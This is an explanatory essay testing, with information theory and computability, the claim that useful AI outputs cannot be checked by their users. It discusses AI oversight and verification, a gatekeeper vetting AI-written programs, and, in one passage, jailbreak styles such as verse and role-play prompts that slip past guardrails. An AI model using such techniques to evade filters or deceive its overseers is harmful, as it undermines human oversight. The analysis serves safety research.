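# Do useful AI outputs carry bits their users cannot check? How to test the claim with information theory

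## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Checking an AI system's output means finding out, before relying on it, whether it does what the user wanted. When the user could have done the work themselves, checking mostly takes patience. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, worry more about systems that work out things their users could not. According to one pessimistic argument, users cannot check such systems at all, because an output helps people only by telling them something new, and people cannot check what they did not already know.

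That argument is about information, so we can analyze it with information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to work out how much a communication line can carry. The theory's unit, the bit, can also measure how much a person learns from an answer and how much of that answer a test confirms. We first need to define the argument's terms. The reader is the person or institution that receives an output and decides whether to use it, and the author is the AI system that produces the output.

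### Lethality 30

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a well-known version of the argument. His *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) gives 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats people in every domain, to be lethal. Number 30 is about checking, and it concerns what he calls a pivotal act, one powerful enough to stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI systems. He says he does not advocate this and uses it only to gauge how much power a pivotal act takes.

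In the copy of the list that MIRI hosts, the premise of item 30 is that any pivotal act people cannot already carry out will depend on the AGI figuring out things people do not know. The AGI "knows, at the least, the fact we didn't previously know", that some sequence of actions leads to the world people want. People would then not be competent to work out all the results of that sequence from their own knowledge. If they could fully understand its effects in advance, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that domain. The conclusion is that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could safely use to save the world only once they had checked it.

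The item also contains the remark that nobody could be sure of seeing through an unaligned human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them. The argument from ignorance has to be judged separately from this point about deceit, because a perfectly honest author can also tell its reader new things.

### Two steps, and three things a reader may not know

Take away the pivotal act and the argument has two steps:

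1. Useful implies new. If an output is of use to a reader, it tells the reader something the reader did not already know.
2. New implies unchecked. If an output tells the reader something the reader did not already know, the reader cannot check it.

Together, the steps imply that no useful output is checkable. The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a step. A single output that is both new and fully checked would refute the step from new to unchecked.

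Read strictly, item 30 claims less than this. It covers pivotal outputs only, and what people cannot do, on its wording, is work out *all* the results. A counterexample to the general step therefore leaves the narrower claim standing. It does cost that claim its stated reason, though. Item 30 gets from "people did not know this" to "people cannot check this" with little more than the word "then". If many outputs are unknown beforehand and easy to check afterwards, something other than novelty has to carry the conclusion. (The list has candidates: items 28 and 29 concern options people cannot search and consequences they cannot foresee.)

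Much of the trouble comes from the word "know", because a reader can be ignorant of at least three things: what the output will be, whether it solves the stated problem, and all the effects it will have once somebody acts on it. Reading the output tells the reader what it is but may not help with the other two.

Yudkowsky illustrates this in item 36 of the same list with the example of showing an air conditioner's design to thirteenth-century people. They would see every part of it and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits physical regularities they have never heard of. They would know the whole output but not whether it works. They could find out by building the air conditioner and holding a hand in front of it, but they would still not know what a leaking refrigerant does. Item 30 rules out such a trial because it requires understanding the plan before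 it executes. That requirement is reasonable for a plan whose failure would kill everyone, but very strict for most other outputs.

The premise of item 30 is about what people did not know before the author produced anything, while its conclusion is about what they can establish once they have the output. A further argument is needed to connect the two.

### The factors of 8,051

A small arithmetic problem illustrates these distinctions. Suppose a reader knows that 8,051 is the product of two different primes and wants to find the smaller one. It cannot exceed the square root of 8,051, about 89.7, because two factors above that would multiply to more than 8,051. The 24 primes up to 89 are therefore the search space, the set of outputs that the reader considers possible before seeing one.

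Suppose the reader has no reason to favour any of the 24 candidates and gives each a probability of 1/24, and the author then answers 83. The surprisal of an output is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the reader gave it, so here it is log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. One bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely candidates. Four bits would reduce 24 candidates to 1.5, and the remaining 0.6 of a bit reduces them to one. Yudkowsky uses the same unit in item 1 of his list, where he notes that a bit the learner could not already predict eliminates at most half the probability mass of the hypotheses under consideration.

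Surprisal depends on the reader. A slightly more alert reader sees that 8,051 is odd, does not end in 5 and has digits that add up to 14, which rules out 2, 3 and 5 as factors. With 21 candidates left, the answer 83 carries about 4.4 bits. A reader who notices that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) already has the answer and learns nothing from being told it. In a sense the question already contained the answer, and measures that allow for computing time are designed to handle such cases.

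Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. It measures how uncertain the reader is before seeing the output. When all 24 candidates are equally likely, every answer has the same surprisal and the entropy is also 4.6 bits. Now suppose the reader gives 83 a probability of 1/2 and splits the other half evenly among the remaining 23 candidates. The entropy falls to about 3.3 bits. If the answer is 83, the reader gets one bit, and if it is 61, the reader gets 5.5. Entropy is also the lower limit on the average number of binary digits in a message that identifies the answer, as Marschak (1969) explains in *Economics of Information Systems*. For the 24 equally likely primes, a sensible code gives eight of them four digits and the other sixteen five, an average of 4.67. Getting closer to 4.585 requires encoding many answers together, and Marschak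 points out that waiting for them to accumulate has its own cost.

The last term is the check, which is any procedure that takes a problem and an output and returns pass or fail. Here the reader multiplies 83 by 97 and gets 8,051. If the author had said 79, the reader would have divided and found a remainder of 72. Finding the factor unaided takes much more work, because a reader who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the 23rd division. The reader had 4.6 bits of uncertainty about the output before seeing it, and is now certain both of what it is and that it solves the problem.

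So factoring 8,051 is a counterexample to the general claim that "new implies unchecked." But the example doesn't address ignorance of effects. If 8,051 were the public key of a toy cipher that relies on factoring being hard, anyone with the answer 83 could read other people's messages. Multiplication would confirm the answer, but it wouldn't show who will read the messages or what happens next.

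### Why a useful output has to be new

The step from useful to new holds up better. The argument for it comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, set out the idea in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of a piece of information is the result the decision-maker can expect with it minus the result they can expect without it, so information gets its value by changing what somebody does.

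SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of summer-school slides from a learned society for probability, gives a short proof that this value is never negative if the information is free. Let U(d) be how good the result of option d is for the reader, and let X be the output. Then

$$\max_d E[U(d)] \;\le\; E\big[\max_d E[U(d) \mid X]\big]$$

The left side is the reader's best expected result when choosing without seeing X. The right side is the expected result when the reader sees X first and then picks the best option given X. If d\* is the best option without seeing X, its expected result is the average, over the possible values of X, of its expected result given each value. For each value, the best option given that value does at least as well as d\*, so the right side cannot be lower than the left. The two sides are equal exactly when d\* is a best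 option for every possible value of X.

Now let X be an output that the reader expected with certainty. Seeing X changes none of the reader's probabilities, so it changes no decision and has zero value as information. An output with positive value as information must therefore have had a probability below one, and hence a surprisal above zero. This proves that, for an ideal reasoner, a useful output must be new.

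Actual readers can also benefit from outputs that tell them nothing new. For example, a system that retypes a table can save its user an afternoon. Item 30 avoids this difficulty by leaving out anything people can already do. Even a small amount of new information can be valuable. A reader who was 90% sure of an answer gains only about 0.15 of a bit when a reliable author confirms it, but that could matter a lot if the decision was close.

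### Value does not grow in proportion to bits

Twice the bits does not mean twice the use, so bit counts do not rank outputs by how much they help. Howard points out that losing all one's money in the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable.

In his worked example, a company bids for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. If the company knows neither, its best bid is 5/4 and its expected profit is 27/96. Learning only its own cost raises that profit to 28/96, a gain of 1/96. Learning only the rival bid raises it to 54/96, a gain of 27/96. The rival's range is twice as wide, so stating the rival bid to the same precision takes one more bit, but that message is worth 27 times as much. Howard's explanation is that a company that knows the rival bid controls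 whether it wins, whereas knowing its own cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money. Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the two gains combined.

Bits about the same question can also differ greatly in value. If the reader of the 8,051 problem can win $240 by naming the smaller factor in one guess, the expected winnings with 24 candidates are $10. One bit cuts the candidates to 12 and doubles the expected winnings to $20, so that bit is worth $10. Two more bits raise the expected winnings to $80, and the last 1.6 bits add $160.

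More bits can even be worth less. Suppose the prize instead goes to anyone who correctly says whether the smaller factor is above 80. Only 83 and 89 are, so a reader without help says no and is right 22 times in 24. Telling the reader the factor's last digit conveys 2.3 bits on average but is worthless, because "no" remains the better bet whatever the digit. Telling the reader whether the factor is above 80 conveys only 0.4 of a bit on average and wins the prize every time. Marschak proves that a communication channel that transmits more information can bring its user a lower expected benefit. He compares valuing information by the number of bits to valuing banknotes by their area.

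Some prediction markets are an exception. They pay according to the logarithm of the probability a trader put on what actually happened. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that under such a rule a trader's expected earnings rise by a fixed sum, set by whoever runs the market, for every bit the trader knows. This holds because the payment is logarithmic, and few decisions outside such markets are rewarded that way.

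Bit counts can therefore show that an output was new to its reader, but they cannot show how much good it does. To find how many of the new bits go unchecked, we still need to measure new information, both for a reader with unlimited computing time and for a more realistic one. We then need to count the bits that a check settles, including a check that sometimes passes bad answers. After that, we can ask what the unsettled bits can do in the world and run the count on AI-written proofs, code and plans.

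## Measuring new information when computing time is ignored

A reader who spots that 8,051 is a difference of two squares learns nothing when told that 83 is a factor. In the extreme case, a reader would instantly see every logical consequence of what they know. Standard probability theory describes such a reader, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1.

### One acceptable answer, zero bits

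The effect is stronger for a number that nobody can factor by eye. Let N be a 2,048-bit number (617 decimal digits) that is the product of two different primes of similar size. Much of the encryption on the internet has relied on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. Roughly 2¹⁰¹⁴ primes lie below the square root of N. A reader who cannot tell which of them divides N gives each a probability of one in 2¹⁰¹⁴, so the smaller factor has a surprisal of about 1,014 bits.

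The ideal reader divides N by every candidate in their head. Exactly one candidate leaves no remainder, so this reader gives it a probability of 1, and its surprisal is −log₂ 1, which is zero. Factoring plays no special part in this. Whenever a problem p has exactly one acceptable answer A, the problem and the check together determine it, and the entropy H is

$$H(A \mid p, \text{check}) = -1 \cdot \log_2 1 = 0$$

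The author's message can still surprise the ideal reader. If several answers would pass, the reader does not know which one the author will send, and the unchecked bits come from that uncertainty. The author may also be unreliable. If the reader thinks there is a one in four chance that the author will send an invalid answer, receiving the correct factor gives the reader log₂(4/3), or about 0.4, bits. All of this information is about the author, not N.

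### The scandal of deduction

*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) proposes a measure of the information a sentence carries through its meaning. By this measure, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information. Given the axioms of Euclidean geometry, the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point carries none either.

Their running example is a census of a community with three inhabitants, a, b and c, each of whom is male or female and young or old. That makes 64 possible descriptions of the community. A sentence carries more information the more descriptions it rules out. If all 64 are equally probable, "a is a young man and b is a young woman" leaves 4 of them and carries log₂(64/4), or 4 bits, while "b is female" leaves 32 and carries one bit. A reader who already has the longer sentence learns nothing from the shorter one, because the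 32 descriptions it rules out are among the 60 already ruled out. The same is true of every valid deduction, since the conclusion rules out only what the premises already rule out.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew that this sounds odd. They compared their quantity to the physicist's ideal gas. It measures the information an "ideal" receiver, who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics, would get from a sentence. They allowed that in some other sense the information in "17 × 19 = 323" could be above zero and "for some people, might even be rather high".

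The logician Jaakko Hintikka later called the problem a scandal of deduction. If deduction never gives anyone new information, it is hard to see what logic and mathematics are for. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) reviews attempts to resolve the problem. Carl Hempel held that a theorem asserts nothing beyond its axioms but can be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed that it follows from them. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that one proposition follows from others. Hintikka distinguished depth information from surface information. Depth information is Carnap and Bar-Hillel's quantity, which deduction never increases and no general procedure can compute. Surface information is computable, and it grows when a step of the argument introduces new individuals, as when a geometer adds a line to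 a figure.

D'Agostino and Floridi object that this does nothing for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", because Hintikka's two quantities coincide there and every propositional deduction still counts as uninformative. Yet Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that recognising the tautologies of this logic is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Wittgenstein's inspection is possible in principle with a truth table, but the table for 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. D'Agostino and Floridi conclude that a measure of information is of little use if people cannot feasibly calculate it, because they could not use it to review what they know. They prefer to grade deductions by the work they take. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) adds that real agents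 with growing computing resources can come as close as one likes to an ideal agent.

The answer to a search problem is also a deduction of this kind. The rules of arithmetic imply that 83 divides 8,051, so this fact is uninformative under the ideal measure, like the rest of mathematics.

### The shortest program that prints the answer

Kolmogorov complexity uses no probabilities, so it needs no ideal reasoner to supply them. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, recall that Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string in 1965 as the length of the shortest program that generates it, and that this length depends on the programming language. In the languages that mathematicians call optimal, the shortest program for a string is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language, because a programmer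 can always put an interpreter for the other language in front of a program written in that language.

A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short program can print it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

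For a reader who already has the problem and the check, the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity K(answer | problem, check). This is the length of the shortest program that prints the answer when it can read the problem and the check as input. To put an upper limit on it, we only need to write one program that works. Suppose the check always finishes with a pass or a fail. List all possible strings in a fixed order, shorter ones before longer ones and alphabetically within each length. Then run these instructions:

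1. Set a counter to zero.
2. Take the next string on the list and run the check on it.
3. If the string passes, add one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached i, print the string and stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

This prints the i-th acceptable answer, aᵢ. The instructions have the same length whatever the problem is, say c bits, and only the number i varies. Writing i in binary takes about log₂ i bits, so

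$$K(a_i \mid p, \text{check}) \le \log_2 i + c$$

One variant of the definition requires every program to mark its own end, and it adds a further term of order log log i.

If only one answer is acceptable, i is 1, its logarithm is zero, and the limit is the constant c, however long the answer is. For factoring N the whole program fits into three short lines of the language Python:

```
d=2
while N%d:d+=1
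print(d)
```

The program tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides N without a remainder. It is 27 characters long, or 216 bits at eight bits each, and it prints a factor of about 1,024 bits. The same program would work for a number with a million digits. On N it would need about 10³⁰⁸ divisions, more than any computer could ever carry out, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores the number of steps.

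The same applies to mathematical proofs. A program given a theorem and a proof-checker can go through all strings until the checker accepts one. If the theorem has a proof, the first one found has a conditional complexity of at most c, even if it runs to thousands of pages. The proof the author sends will usually come later in the list of valid proofs, at some position i, and specifying it takes up to log₂ i more bits. Those bits record which valid proof the author chose, including its notation, the order of its lemmas and any comments the checker skips, and have no bearing on whether the theorem is true.

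### Useful outputs that add almost nothing

By both measures, the only acceptable answer to a hard search problem adds at most a constant number of bits. Yet the factor of N would be very useful to a spy who holds a message encrypted with N. So a useful output need not be new, if newness means what the output adds for a reader with unlimited computing time.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that an output can have value as information only if its surprisal is above zero. The proof assumes that value and surprisal are measured for the same reasoner, and the factor of N is worthless to the ideal reader. It doesn't apply here because we measured surprisal for the ideal reader and value for the spy.

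One step of the pessimistic argument therefore fails under either measure. Under the ideal measure, 83 does not count as new, so it is no longer a counterexample to "new implies unchecked". But then an output need not be new to help people. Under a measure that suits people, helpful outputs count as new again, but so does 83, which its reader checked completely.

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky rejects a similar use of Kolmogorov complexity, the argument that an AI system cannot improve itself without outside input because a closed system cannot gain complexity. He accepts the mathematics but concludes that more complexity does not mean more ability, since anyone can raise their own complexity by swallowing "a bucket of random bits". In his example, a program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth, makes them compete and prints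 the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program that specifies the tournament. Random changes to a few million of its genes would raise its complexity, but purposeful changes would add little, because one could describe the purpose instead of listing each change.

Given an AI system's code, its prompt and a record of its random choices, any output also adds only a constant number of bits, however much it helps, because a short program can reproduce it by running the system again. A page of coin flips adds thousands of bits, though it helps almost nobody.

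### Chaitin's theorem

Arguments about checking also use Kolmogorov complexity to show a limit on what anyone can prove. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin found this limit, and *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) states that for every consistent and sufficiently strong theory there is a constant c such that the theory cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than c.

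The proof uses another search program. For a given number n, it goes through all possible proofs until it finds a valid one of a statement of the form "K(x) > n", and then prints that x. The program consists of the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed part, which includes a sound proof-checker, meaning one that accepts proofs only of true statements. If the fixed part has 1,000 bits and n is 1,011, which takes 10 bits in binary, the whole program has 1,010 bits.

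If the search succeeded, a 1,010-bit program would print a string after the proof-checker had accepted a proof that the string needs more than 1,011 bits. That proof's conclusion would be false, and a sound proof-checker cannot accept it. So the search never succeeds, and no string has an acceptable proof that its complexity exceeds 1,011 bits. Yet nearly all of the infinitely many strings are that complex, because fewer than 2¹⁰¹² have a program of 1,011 bits or less.

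Chaitin took this to support a broader "heuristic principle", that a set of axioms cannot prove a theorem substantially more complex than the axioms themselves. The principle is false for plain Kolmogorov complexity, because a few axioms prove "x = x" for every number x, including numbers that take a billion bits to specify. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* quotes his repaired version, that one cannot prove a theorem more complex than the axioms "and know that one has done this".

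Calude and Jürgensen, in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, preserved the original principle by changing the measure. They subtract the length of a string from its complexity, so "x = x" scores low because it contains x twice. They also proved that the probability that a true sentence of length n has a proof tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence is true does not. This result concerns sentences drawn at random, so it doesn't prevent readers from checking statements by an author who sends a proof with each one.

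### Complex outputs that are easy to certify

Chaitin's theorem can be used to make an argument that looks much stronger than item 30. Suppose a policy divides outputs into those that comply and those that do not, and that compliant outputs exist at every level of complexity. As before, Chaitin's program searches for a proof that a fixed, sound verifier accepts, this time of the statement "x complies and K(x) > n". If it found such a proof for a large n, it would print x from fewer than n bits, which contradicts the statement. So above some threshold the verifier accepts no such proof, although infinitely many strings x satisfy the statement. The argument concludes that no fixed verifier can certify compliant outputs above a certain complexity, and that more computing power would not help.

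The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The unprovable statement joins two claims with "and", and Chaitin's theorem already makes one of them, K(x) > n, unprovable, so joining any other claim to it also gives an unprovable statement. For example, "x = x and K(x) > n" has no proof, even though "x = x" is trivial to verify. To test whether compliance adds any difficulty, we can have the program search for proofs of "x complies" alone. It prints the first string for which it finds one, and no contradiction arises, because "x complies" contains no lower bound on the length of a program for x.

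A simple policy shows that the conclusion is false. Suppose an output complies if it contains an even number of ones. Half of all strings of any given length comply, so compliant strings exist at every level of complexity, as the argument assumes. A million coin tosses, written as ones and zeros with a final digit added to make the number of ones even, form a compliant string whose complexity is almost certainly close to a million bits. A verifier a few lines long can still certify that the string complies by counting the ones. It cannot prove that the string is complex. Chaitin's repaired principle likewise allows a proof about an object far more complex than the axioms, but not a proof that the object is that complex.

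More serious policies than parity behave the same way. For example, suppose an output complies if it consists of a theorem followed by a valid formal proof. These outputs also reach every level of complexity, because "x = x" is a theorem for every x, and a proof-checker can certify all of them. So the supposed limit does not apply to verified answers to hard problems.

### Prompts that no filter can rank by complexity

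Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a similar inference about chatbots. He models a guardrail, a filter meant to block prompts asking for dangerous material, as a checker that accepts a statement only if there is a proof it can verify. His main theorem is that for any such checker there is a truth about unacceptable prompts that it cannot verify. From this he infers that any policy will let through some adversarial prompts that make the system release information attackers can use to harm people.

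The true statement in Vassilev's proof is "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is an unacceptable prompt. This is K(x) > n again. A filter does not need to decide whether it is true, and the proof does not address whether x asks for bomb-making instructions. Vassilev also defines the set containing x as the prompts that the policy deems unacceptable and blocks, so x has not got past the policy. His search algorithm goes through these prompts one by one, which assumes they can be listed mechanically.

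Suppose a policy blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb". The set of blocked prompts is infinite, as his proof requires, because an attacker can always add more harmless words in front. A plain text search finds all of these prompts. The theorem fully applies to this policy, yet no forbidden prompt gets through.

This is a very poor policy. People can ask for the same instructions in verse, inside a role-play, with pictures made of text characters, or step by step over a long conversation. Vassilev lists these techniques, and they are good evidence that guardrails are weak. They work because a rule that a machine can apply differs from the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and that difference is just as large for short, simple prompts.

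Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, and it has an additional problem. A prompt can never be much more complex than it is long, since a program can contain the text and print it. With finitely many prompts, only finitely many statements of the form K(x) > n are true, and a checker with all of them built in as axioms would miss none. Nobody could compile such a list, but the theorem is supposed to hold for any checker. The proof also has a problem in the case where short algorithms generate every blocked prompt. Vassilev notes that the statement is then false, that the checker therefore cannot verify it, and that this satisfies the theorem. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify.

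### Short programs that no rulebook clears

Certifying compliance itself has limits, and complexity does not cause them. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who reads the code and decides whether each one may run. The policy forbids programs from ever performing one operation, which he calls opening the safe. The gatekeeper's rulebook is checkable if every program it covers has a finite certificate that a procedure can verify in finite time.

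Every unsafe program has such a certificate: the number of steps after which it opens the safe. The gatekeeper verifies it by running the program for that long. But no sound rulebook provides a certificate for every safe program. For any program M and input w, one can write a new program that simulates M on w and opens the safe if the simulation stops. This new program is safe exactly when M runs forever on w. If every safe program had a certificate, the gatekeeper could search for the new program's certificate while running M on w. Either the gatekeeper would find a certificate, which would prove that M never stops on w, or M would stop. The gatekeeper could therefore decide whether any program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

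Here the unproved statement is only that the program complies, and complexity plays no part in it. Anyone can see from its code that a program that publishes a fixed number and then returns complies, however complex the number is. Pérez-Acle describes a tiny program that goes through 4, 6, 8 and so on and opens the safe if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. It complies exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproved, is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any test that anyone could run, but no one can currently certify it.

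He also constructs a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would open the safe, and the rulebook would have certified an unsafe program. Because the rulebook is sound, no certificate exists, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is only a constant number of bits longer than the rulebook's verifier. The construction resembles Chaitin's, which also uses a program that searches all proofs to contradict the one it finds. But this program escapes certification because it refers to the rulebook, and its length reflects only the space that reference takes.

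Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that trouble comes from adversarial programs and seldom from typical ones. A gatekeeper also does not have to classify every program. A checkable list is enough if it contains everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse, and an honest author can write programs that are on the list.

His gatekeeper knows the policy, may read all the code and has unlimited time, and he remarks that "the obstruction that remains is computational, not informational". The measures in this section imply the same, which is a serious drawback for testing checkability. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver knows all of mathematics, so learning whether the Goldbach program is safe gives it zero bits, as does learning the smaller factor of N. But a person can confirm the factor with one division, while nobody can yet confirm that the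 program is safe.

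## Measuring new information for a reader with limited computing time

The ideal reader learned nothing from the factor of N because that reader had unlimited computing time. Cryptographers and complexity theorists, who study how much computing a problem requires, have several measures of information that limit computing time or penalize its use. By most of these measures, the factor is new information for an ordinary reader, but the amount ranges from about a hundred to about a thousand bits.

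### Putting a price on running time

The simplest way to account for limited computing time is to add a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Lu and Oliveira, 2022) defines the time-bounded complexity Kᵗ(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends only on the length of x. The three-line factoring program no longer counts, because 10³⁰⁸ divisions would exceed any sensible time limit. A program that contains the factor and prints it always finishes in time, and it needs slightly more than 1,024 bits.

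Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that anyone who has N and the leading half of a factor's binary digits can quickly compute the rest, so a program of about 512 bits is enough for a reader who already has his algorithm. A much shorter fast program might exist, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no deadline and charges for time instead:

$$Kt(x \mid y) = \min_{M,\,t} \{\, |M| + \lceil \log_2 t \rceil \;:\; M \text{ prints } x \text{ from input } y \text{ in } t \text{ steps} \,\}$$

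Here |M| is the length of the program M in bits. Doubling the running time raises Kt by one, the same as adding one bit to the program. This weighting makes sense for a reader who doesn't know which program to run, because running all 2^|M| bit strings of that length for t steps each takes 2^|M| × t steps, whose logarithm is |M| + log₂ t. Unlike plain Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out.

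Exhaustive search puts a ceiling on Kt. Suppose a problem has one acceptable answer among W candidates, and it takes at most s steps to generate a candidate and check it. The search program has a fixed length of c bits and finishes within W × s steps, so

$$Kt(\text{answer} \mid p, \text{check}) \le c + \lceil \log_2 W + \log_2 s \rceil$$

The term log₂ W is the surprisal of the answer for a reader who considers all W candidates equally likely. For the factor of 8,051 it is 4.6 bits, and if a division takes 50 steps, checking a candidate adds another 5.6 bits. With numbers this small, c is larger than either term. Any method faster than trying every candidate lowers the upper bound.

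Conversely, an answer with a low Kt is easy to find. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, proves this for formal proofs of tautologies. For i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, his algorithm runs every program under every time limit for which the program's length plus the logarithm of the limit equals i, and checks whether the output is a valid proof. It finds the proof with the lowest Kt in time at most exponential in that Kt. No algorithm can do much better, because an algorithm that finds a proof in T steps is itself a description of that proof, so the proof's Kt is at most the algorithm's length plus log₂ T.

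Krajíček also shows that some formulas have short proofs with a high Kt. This holds in every proof system where no algorithm finds proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest proof, and under plausible assumptions nearly all complete proof systems have this property. A reader can check such a proof quickly because it is short, but would need a very long time to find it. The pessimistic argument implies that no such proofs exist.

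### Knowledge as what the reader could not have produced

Kt can attribute a lot of new information to a random output even when the reader could have produced an equally good one without the author. Suppose the reader needs any 1,024-bit prime, and the author draws one at random and sends it. Short programs are scarce, so this prime almost certainly has a Kt of over 1,000 bits. But about one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, so the reader could have found one by drawing random numbers and testing them.

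*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives a definition that fits a reader with limited computing time. A message gives no knowledge if it is something the reader "could have computed for himself" in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. For random messages, the reader only needs to be able to produce messages with the same, or almost the same, probability distribution.

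Goldreich and Petrank (1997), in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, compare knowledge with information as Shannon measures it. If Alice sends Bob the results of n coin tosses, he receives n bits of information but no knowledge, since he could have tossed the coins himself. If she sends him the factors of a number he already has, he receives no information but, assuming factoring is infeasible, a lot of knowledge, because he can now do things he couldn't before, such as extract square roots modulo that number.

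Goldwasser and colleagues used the definition to study how little a proof can reveal. Let x be a number that the reader cannot factor, and let y be a smaller number that shares no factor with it. Then y is a quadratic residue modulo x if some square leaves remainder y when divided by x. Modulo 15, for example, 4 is a residue and 2 is not, because the squares of numbers that share no factor with 15 leave only the remainders 1 and 4. Someone who knows the factors of x can easily tell whether y is a residue, but for suitably chosen y, nobody knows a fast way to tell without them.

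An author who has the factors could convince the reader that y is not a residue by sending them. Or the two could do the following:

1. The reader secretly tosses a coin and picks a random number z that shares no factor with x.
2. On heads, the reader sends the remainder of z² modulo x. On tails, the reader sends the remainder of z²y.
3. The author says whether the coin came up heads or tails.
4. They repeat this many times, and the reader accepts if the author is right every time.

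If y is not a residue, heads always gives a residue and tails never does, so the author can always tell them apart. If y is a residue, both results are random residues with the same distribution, so the author can only guess. A lying author passes all 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The author's replies just repeat the reader's own coin tosses. An honest reader could have written the whole exchange alone, so it gives them no knowledge beyond the fact that y is not a residue. A dishonest reader can learn more by sending a number of their choice, such as 42, in place of z², because the reply reveals whether 42 is a residue. Goldwasser and colleagues add steps that prevent this. The result is a zero-knowledge proof, which gives even a cheating reader essentially nothing except the truth of the statement.

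They also report a theorem by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, every problem in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. So an author who has solved a hard search problem can either give the reader the solution or prove that one exists without revealing it. The solution may give the reader a thousand new bits, all of which the reader can check, while the proof convinces the reader that a solution exists and reveals nothing else. The amount of new information can therefore vary independently of whether the reader can check it, whereas the pessimistic argument requires new information to be uncheckable.

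A zero-knowledge proof is of limited use to the person who receives it. The recipient could have made up the transcript, so it convinces nobody else. A spy who receives a zero-knowledge proof of some fact about N still cannot read the message encrypted with N. The proof is useful when a decision depends on whether the fact is true, as when a bank wants to know that a customer has a valid password.

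Goldreich and Petrank prefer to measure knowledge by the number of bits a helper would have to send so that a reader with limited time could reproduce what the conversation provided. A simpler measure is the length of the shortest hint that would do the same, but a hint is fixed in advance, so it cannot depend on the reader's coin tosses. They construct an exchange in which Alice sends a single bit and no hint of polynomial length can replace her. Hint length works well for the factor of N, where Coppersmith's result puts it at 512 bits or less.

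### Entropy for a limited observer

Cryptographers have also adapted entropy to observers with limited computing time. *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility* (Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin, 2007) studies how random something appears to such an observer who also has some related information. In one version, HILL entropy, a source has k bits if no fast test can distinguish it from a source with k bits of real entropy. For example, a good generator can stretch a 128-bit secret into a million bits that look random. The output has at most 128 bits of Shannon entropy but about a million bits of HILL entropy.

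Unpredictability entropy measures how hard X is to guess from Z. X has k bits of it if no circuit of a certain size can guess X from Z with probability above 2⁻ᵏ. In a thesis on cryptography, Skorski describes this as the weakest assumption under which one can derive a key from X, and notes that X may still have no HILL entropy.

The factor of N is such a case. It is very hard to guess from N, so its unpredictability entropy is high. But its HILL entropy is practically zero, because a fast test can distinguish it from anything more random by dividing N by it and checking for a remainder. A source with even one bit of real entropy would fail that test at least half the time. So for a problem with one acceptable answer, a fast check makes the two measures differ.

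### Information that a given reader can use

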